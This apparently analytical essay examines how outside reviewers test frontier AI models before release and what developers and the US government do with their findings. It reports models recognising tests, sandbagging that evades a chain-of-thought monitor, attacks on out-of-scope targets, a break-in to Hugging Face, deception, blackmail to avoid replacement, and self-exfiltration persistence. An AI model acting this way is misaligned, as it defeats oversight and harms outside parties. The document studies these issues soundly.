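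Barnett and Thiergart do accept that a failed search can provide some evidence when the concern is misuse by people. The reviewers only need to get more out of the model than an attacker would, not find everything it could ever do. They may also have a model without safeguards, or the ability to retrain it, which the attacker lacks. A skilled team with that kind of access could give fairly good evidence against misuse by amateurs. The evidence would be much weaker against a well-funded state, and it would also weaken if somebody stole the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations at the time met even the easier standard.

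### When the model recognises a test

Models can now often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they usually would. Their chain of thought sometimes contains remarks about being in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends.

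The falsification rate fell from 36% for Sol to 0.17% for Astra. Someone reading the card quickly could take this as a large improvement in honesty, and it may be one, but Apollo, which produced the figures, declined to draw that conclusion.

The percentages count only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rate of recognition could be higher. They also depend on which tests were used, so comparisons between models make sense only within the same set. Forkast, a trade publication, reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in an earlier Apollo review, compared with the 27.7% in the Astra card.

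If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can make it look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real settings. But AISI points out that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they did damage. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could make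 the same mistake and attack real ones.

More worryingly, a model might hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. These experiments show that Astra can deceive testers when told to, but not that it does so of its own accord.

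One partial remedy is to make the test look like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each from where the earlier model's last turn began. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test less often, in 9.6% of cases, and produced 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Among tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%. This is better evidence of improvement than most of the artificial tests, though it comes from the developer, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

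METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result from a model that is good at recognising tests is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence, such as information about how the developer trained it.

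### What tests of a finished model cannot reach

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The harm happened before any release, so no review that began only when the models were nearly ready for customers could have prevented it.

The cause lay partly outside the model. Whether an AI agent can escape from a test depends on the developer's network settings, the permissions the developer gives the agent, and whether anybody is watching. A reviewer who sends questions to a model through an API sees none of these. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training a powerful model and using it internally could cause a catastrophe before release, and METR made the same point about internal use when it reviewed GPT-4.5.

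Reviewers can examine these risks only from inside the company, through embedded assessments, of which METR had carried out two short ones by September 2026. An outside review before release does not show how safely the developer handles the model internally unless it included work of that kind. Internal handling matters more to the public than to the typical buyer, who mostly needs to know how the released product behaves. An insurer or investor with a stake in the developer should care about both.

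### Who chose the reviewer and who could block publication

In most voluntary reviews, the developer chooses the reviewer. ITPro reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release, although similar bodies in the United States had access. Anthropic said this was because no organisation outside the US had access. That may be the whole reason, but the case shows that even a government institute with a long-standing relationship with the developer depends on an invitation.

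A reviewer who depends on fees from developers has a reason to avoid offending them. So does one who charges nothing, because seeing the next model still requires the developer's permission, so the absence of a fee does not prove independence.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR is unusually frank about what it was free to publish. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

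METR's account gives good reason to trust this particular report, but outsiders would not see any report that a developer blocked. Suppose reviewers write ten honest reports, three of them alarming, and developers block those three. Everything the public reads is then true, but it gives too favourable a picture. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its veto in this way, and it printed AISI's finding about attacks on outside targets in its own system card. But because developers can have a veto, outsiders cannot take the absence of an alarming report as a good sign. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to remove only sensitive information, and that reviewers tell readers whether the removals affect the conclusions.

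It also helps if the reviewer has its own place to publish. The Astra card presents the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its summary of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) findings does not compare the two models' rates of attack on outside targets. Someone who read only the card would not have learned that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI reported this in its own post on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

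### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

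- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who instead received their plants by random assignment.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool at a fixed rate.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, which are fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers measured the share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

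The changes were all made together, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them would help alone. Random assignment without repeat measurements, for instance, might have helped much less.

The Gujarat auditors were professionals with official approval, and most of the false reports disappeared when their incentives changed, so the incentives were largely to blame, a lesson that also applies to AI. No comparable misconduct is on record against METR, Apollo or AISI, and all three have published results that embarrassed developers. Pressure on AI reviewers is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which tests to run in the available days or whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable". Bias in these choices is harder to catch than a false reading, because there is no instrument to check them against.

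The Gujarat remedies would be harder to apply to voluntary AI reviews. The regulator in Gujarat could impose them, but a developer that dislikes its randomly assigned reviewer can withdraw from a voluntary review. With so few capable reviewers, random assignment would often pick the same ones anyway. Repeat measurements look more practical. A developer could keep the exact checkpoint that the reviewers tested and let a second team, paid by someone else, rerun a random sample of the tests. That would check whether the first team reported its results correctly, but not whether it chose the right tests.

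### Government reviewers

Developers do not pay government institutes, which removes one source of pressure. The other questions still apply, and outsiders also need to ask whether politicians can interfere.

AISI's weakness is its access to models. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that US testers went first because these were American companies, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was therefore shut out for only a few weeks, if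 at all. Even so, a foreign government had shown that it could try to decide what AISI tested and when, and AISI has an interest in staying on good terms with that government.

CAISSI has access, but it is short of money and has no permanent head. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired Collin Burns as director and dismissed him within days. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that the government forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. A centre whose director can lose the job over a past employer is poorly placed to resist pressure about its findings.

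The centre's ties to the White House have also grown closer. Besides the informal reporting that two former officials described to the Associated Press, the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The three officials would report to the president's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, whose office had made the request about AISI. Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. They cited no finding that had been altered or muted, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the centre had stopped publishing.

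Secrecy makes it harder to settle such worries. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told a handful of technology firms at a meeting in August that they would not publish the framework for voluntary reviews. Some in the industry feared that companies not at the meeting would avoid the process because they knew too little about it. Buyers are unlikely to find out how a review works if AI companies cannot.

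Others argue, plausibly, that closeness to the president could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre has been easy to ignore. NDTV notes that the White House left it out of a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part. Officials who work near the president's advisers could get a faster response to an alarming result than a small office in Commerce could. More money would also allow longer and deeper tests.

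But these gains would go mainly to the government, which sees the results anyway. Outsiders would benefit indirectly if the government stopped a dangerous release, but they would have no more reason to believe that a particular model was safe. The White House also wants the United States to lead in AI, so it has an interest in good news about American models. Until CAISI publishes findings about those models again, including unfavorable ones, a buyer who learns that CAISI tested a model should conclude little more than that the test took place.

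## What developers do with the advice

Advice from a pre-release review is non-binding. The developer has no duty to respond to it or disclose that it exists, and doesn't need the reviewer's approval to release the model. The developer may accept all or part of the advice, dispute it, or release the model despite it. Customers can't tell which happened from seeing the model on sale, and outsiders usually find out only if the developer tells them or lets the reviewer do so.

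Non-binding advice can still affect what a company does if the company's own rules require it to act on a finding. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An outside tester who shows that a model has reached the threshold should therefore trigger that rule. But OpenAI decides whether the model has reached it and what counts as "sufficiently", and it can revise the rule.

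An outsider who wants to know what became of the advice should look for a record with three parts:

1. what the reviewer advised, preferably in the reviewer's own words;
2. what the developer changed in response;
3. who checked the change, and whether they checked the version that the developer released.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest public example of advice against deployment dates from May 2025. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it still wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic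 published the advice in the model's system card.

Anthropic had seen much of the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's results largely, but not entirely, to a fault it already knew about, which was that the early snapshots too readily obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model). Anthropic put the model through several rounds of further training and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out, then judged that it had largely fixed the fault.

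Anthropic also disputed part of the evidence. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used obviously invented company names, so Anthropic was unsure how dangerous the snapshot would be in ordinary use. It still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

The third part of the record is missing, because Anthropic states that it has no results from Apollo's evaluations for the final model. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios, which led it to believe that the released model behaved roughly like other models already in use. That may well be true, but Anthropic was checking its own fix. Some of its other results were still troubling. In one contrived scenario, where the model had to either accept being replaced or blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when it had read that its replacement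 shared its values.

Anthropic never released the snapshot that Apollo warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But it would probably have kept training an early snapshot anyway, and the case can't show what it would have done if Apollo had said the same about the finished model a week before launch. The advice also covered internal use, but Anthropic's reply, printed directly below it, doesn't address whether employees should have been using the snapshot in the meantime.

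Quartz reports that the American and British government institutes also tested Opus 4 before its release, focusing on potential catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. A salesperson could truthfully have said that three outside bodies had examined the model. A customer who heard only this would not have known that one of them had advised against deploying an earlier version, or that Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final version.

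The timing of a review involves a trade-off. Early advice can still influence training, but the reviewer must return to test the final model. A review in the last week covers the final model but leaves the developer time for little more than patches. Anthropic ran into this problem with a flaw it found itself. Once Claude Opus 4 believed that it had begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this behaviour very late, and the released model still largely showed it. The company did not consider it an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and because models rarely started such attempts.

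### Weaknesses in safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had found in their safeguards. Most were specific faults that engineers could fix, and the companies seem to have welcomed the findings.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and other software for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

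This was an impressive response, but the product was already on the market. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, and found the weaknesses later, when it attacked the released version. Anyone who cites this case as a success for pre-release review is therefore exaggerating. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI attacked the product again after the repair.

AISI's work with OpenAI is more fully documented. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, continuing through their launches in July and August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and it retrained parts of its screening software. AISI then tested the strengthened system, and the process repeated. According to OpenAI, AISI judged the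 safeguards substantially stronger by the end. OpenAI does not say how long repairs took or state that it fixed every weakness.

OpenAI had also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat reports that 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that the company used the findings to deploy fixes before launch.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that the two institutes found before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them directly. One attack exposed a more general problem, so Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of blocking that attack alone. Anthropic was still using another, recent attack to improve its defences when it published the paper. It does not say how long any repair took. The institutes studied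 successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so they could have noticed failed repairs, but Anthropic does not say which repairs they retested.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has taken on a different task at Anthropic, judging the company's written arguments about risk. In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on redacted and unredacted drafts and on Anthropic's answers to METR's questions.

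METR agreed with the overall risk assessment but was less satisfied with Anthropic's case for it, and had to take many of the company's answers on trust. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and with a second one by its own internal team, and saw many ways to improve both the report and its safeguards. It did not endorse every concern and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Outsiders can therefore read the argument, the criticism and the reply, which most reviews don't allow.

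The strongest comparable case of 2026 concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report dated 11 February, and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, and promised an updated review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. For the second review, METR also had the unredacted report and assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions.

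METR checked a written argument about Opus 4.6 when the model was already in use. A better report gives outsiders firmer grounds for their beliefs about the model but doesn't make the model safer. METR's advice could affect only how Anthropic used the model from then on and how it trained and assessed the next one.

In another review, published in May, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It advised Anthropic to survey more of its staff, with better questions, about how they used the model, and to report evidence that would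 give earlier warning.

A headline that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate, but readers would not learn that Anthropic's evidence had failed to persuade METR. METR agreed partly because of evidence that did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### When the review is short, late or missing

A developer cannot act on advice it has not yet received. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had shortened testing through automation and other efficiencies and was confident in its methods.

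OpenAI's reply has some merit, since automated tests take only days. Expert red teaming and human uplift studies are harder to speed up because they depend on people's time. If a developer cuts testing time from months to days, the tests it drops will mostly be of these two kinds, and it will lose any advice they would have produced.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is more about documentation than testing. Google made the model available in late March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. When Claude Opus 4 came out that May, Fortune (2025) noted that both Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for late or missing model cards.

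People outside Google were using the model for weeks before the model card was published, so it had been released in the ordinary sense, whatever Google called it. During those weeks, they could not use the card to find out what testing Google had done, let alone whether anyone had advised against the release. The delay doesn't show that Google had skipped a review or ignored advice.

In 2026, reviews could still be unfinished when a model was released, as AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI disclosed this, to its credit, but it had decided to release the model without the remaining results.

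### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it makes these decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, which recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI (2025) states that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

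OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with external experts as one of many sources for a risk assessment, alongside model evaluations, literature reviews, market analyses and the company's experience with earlier models. Advice from Apollo or AISI may therefore reach decision-makers only as part of a larger body of evidence, with OpenAI's own staff judging how much weight to give it.

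OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach those bodies.

A reviewer who starts shortly before the public launch will have missed the decision to let employees use the model. The attack on Hugging Face showed how much can go wrong before a model is released.

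OpenAI's recent conduct shows that it will accept delay. In the same post, it says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one got limited internet access during training. That halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. OpenAI also decided itself to place GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, which required stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

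An outsider would most want a reviewer's warning to reach the board committee, because it can stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models at CAISI and its predecessor, to its board and to the committee, which he will join soon. His experience should help the committee understand what a test result can and can't support. His appointment also creates another tie between CAISI and a company whose models it tests.

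### Whether developers prefer advice that is cheap to follow

The table sets out the three-part record for the main cases.

| Review | What the reviewer advised or found | What the developer changed | Who checked the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4 | Do not deploy this version | Further training; a missing dataset restored | Anthropic, with its own tests |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Two weaknesses | Both fixed within one business day | No outside check reported |
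| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Product, enforcement and classifier changes | AISI, over repeated rounds |
| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Several weaknesses | Patches and one redesign; one still in progress | The institutes saw later versions; no retest of particular repairs reported |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | A critical review of the first version | A revised report | METR, for the text of the report |

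Developers seem to act quickly on flaws that are easy to fix. A weakness in a safeguard is easy to demonstrate, the repair rarely affects the launch date, and the company has strong commercial reasons to make it. But developers have also made harder changes. Anthropic redesigned a safeguard when a patch would have stopped the particular attack, and OpenAI gave up 11 days of training on its most valuable models.

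There is much less evidence about advice to delay. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is the table's only case of a reviewer opposing deployment, and it concerned a version that Anthropic was still changing. None of the cases shows a developer postponing a finished model because an independent reviewer advised it to. The delays at OpenAI followed its own tests and incidents. A government request, such as the one over GPT-5.6, brings pressures that Apollo or METR cannot exert.

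Developers may not have delayed releases on reviewers' advice because they ignore such advice when it is expensive to follow, or because they hardly ever receive it. AISI disclaims responsibility for release decisions, and its published work consists of findings about capabilities and safeguards. METR's recommendations to Anthropic were about evidence and surveys. A reviewer who depends on the developer for access may also hesitate to recommend a delay. If reviewers seldom advise delay, outsiders can learn little from the lack of delays about how developers would respond to that advice.

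The second explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern, but both lead to the same practical conclusion. Outsiders can reasonably expect that a developer patched the specific flaws a reviewer reported, especially if the reviewer tested again. They have no similar grounds to assume that a reviewer's serious objection would have stopped the launch.

### How far the published cases are typical

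Most of these cases are public because a developer chose to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic released their September 2025 accounts on the same day, and both companies were promoting their partnerships with the government institutes. CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders can follow what happened to the advice in only a handful of them.

Outsiders could greatly overestimate how often developers follow advice if they hear less about the advice that developers ignore. Suppose that reviewers give 40 pieces of advice and developers follow 20. If outsiders hear about 8 of the 20 that developers followed and 1 of the 20 that they ignored, the published rate would be 8 out of 9, or 89%, when the true rate was 50%. Nobody outside the companies and their reviewers knows the real numbers.

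Disclosure rules add to the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before outside assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for flaws that attackers could exploit, and security researchers commonly allow it. But the developer will often have repaired a flaw by the time the public reads about it. A flaw that is too expensive to repair may be made public much later, or never, unless the reviewer can publish after a fixed period.

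Leaks distort the public record in the opposite direction, because people rarely tell a newspaper that their employer gave testers plenty of time and followed their advice. The report about OpenAI's shortened testing may have been accurate, but stories of that kind over-represent reviews that went badly. Anthropic's decision to publish Apollo's advice is valuable partly because it fits neither pattern, since the company itself released something that embarrassed it.

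Newer agreements may produce a fairer sample. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that the participating companies had no right to approve its publication, though some of METR's earlier agreements gave companies that right. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer assessments by Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

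These terms would make it harder to hide a bad result, but they do less to show how the company responds to one. According to thezvi, none of the first assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

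## When a voluntary review works as a permission

In June 2026 OpenAI held a finished model back from the public because the US government asked it to. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The law did not require OpenAI to agree. But if a developer has good reason to fear what will happen if it refuses, a voluntary review starts to work as a permission. Outsiders then learn less from the developer's participation, and they may conclude too much from the result.

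### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The administration had been moving towards pre-release testing since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to the 50 in its preview of the model. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was also considering a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments.

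The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder, and it also cut the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. The Next Web, a technology news site, says review changed from mandatory to voluntary as well, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the texts and found no such change. The law firm's comparison seems the better evidence, unless the two were looking at different drafts.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Public access ended worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit's lawsuit over the review framework. The government had never before used this export-control authority on access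 to an AI model.

That is a plaintiff's account, but press reports agree on the essentials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign access, and that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. The company withdrew them from Americans too, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality in time.

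Access returned in stages, with Mythos 5 going first to a limited set of "trusted partners" designated by government agencies. Their names and the criteria for choosing them are not public. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the bureau lifted all the controls. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had meanwhile worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security.

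The public was already using these models when the controls took effect, so the government was not refusing permission for a new release. But other developers could see that the Commerce Department was able to take a model off the market in an afternoon.

### The GPT-5.6 preview and launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need the government's approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was limiting access at the government's request.

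Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the list of participants with the government. Roytburg and Nolan, like Axios, report that the government approved the participants through a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

During the preview, CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

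A White House official disputed the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies. On this account, OpenAI chose to wait, to let CAISI test further, and then to launch.

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the preview partly because the order's framework for voluntary reviews did not exist yet. OpenAI hoped for a "repeatable process" to replace case-by-case bargaining. On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what the final version contained or when companies would start using it.

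The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process will get the details. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication. A White House official acknowledged this but told reporters that the administration was not going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

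The secrecy drew immediate criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, list of participants and legal authority.

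The lawsuit has produced little so far. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a first batch of 132 pages, released by mid-September, in which the government had blacked out nearly everything except some officials' names. Later in the autumn the administration declined to hand over key documents, and it does not appear to have published the framework since.

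The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up on 4 October, might have been expected to take the framework over. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out. Its public work has been on other things:

- It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its recommendations are due in February 2027.
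- It is working out how companies should report incidents, and is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.
- It has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, as the conservative site RedState, in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), reports.
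- It is following up the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

None of these tasks includes publishing the review framework or explaining how it applies to a particular model. Outsiders could eventually read the auditors' findings, but only if the companies or the government release them.

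### The case that this is licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that the United States now effectively has one for frontier models. The think tank concedes that no single step created it, but argues that the steps together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it.

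The government did not need to threaten OpenAI openly for the voluntary review to work as a permission. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress argues were an implicit threat to every developer. The think tank accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but they could still have worked as a threat.

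The think tank's main worry is favouritism. If the rules and the list of trusted partners are both secret, officials could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through, and outsiders could not tell. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The think tank wants the government to keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but under a temporary grant from Congress, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

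Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and has since become a critic, has reached a similar view from the other side of politics, arguing that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". He does not oppose all regulation. His 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. One reason it gave was that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. If that is right, requiring permission for each new model is a poor way to regulate even when the rules are public.

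An informal system can also be harder on a company than a formal one. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, ask for reasons and appeal. When officials want a developer to delay a launch, the developer has no published criteria to satisfy and no decision to challenge, because the White House maintains that it has not made one.

### The case that it is voluntary

The administration's best argument starts with the order, which gives agencies no authority to require a licence or preclearance. No rule obliged OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The controls on Anthropic came from export law, which the government could have used without the order.

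Voluntary review can also be defended on practical grounds, because officials can use it before a law exists and change it as models and tests change. In June officials faced models with strong hacking skills and had no finished process for dealing with them. They asked for a short period of limited access and tested further, and the public had the model within two weeks. Congress would have needed far longer to pass a law, and fixed criteria might have been out of date by then.

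Supporters of self-regulation make a related case about the September Accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step because it offers a path to industry standards without a statute. But the Accord's commitments are public, so this praise does not easily extend to a framework that the public cannot read.

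The argument from the order is incomplete, because the clause does not limit the government's other powers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients soon after the signing that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected standards, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

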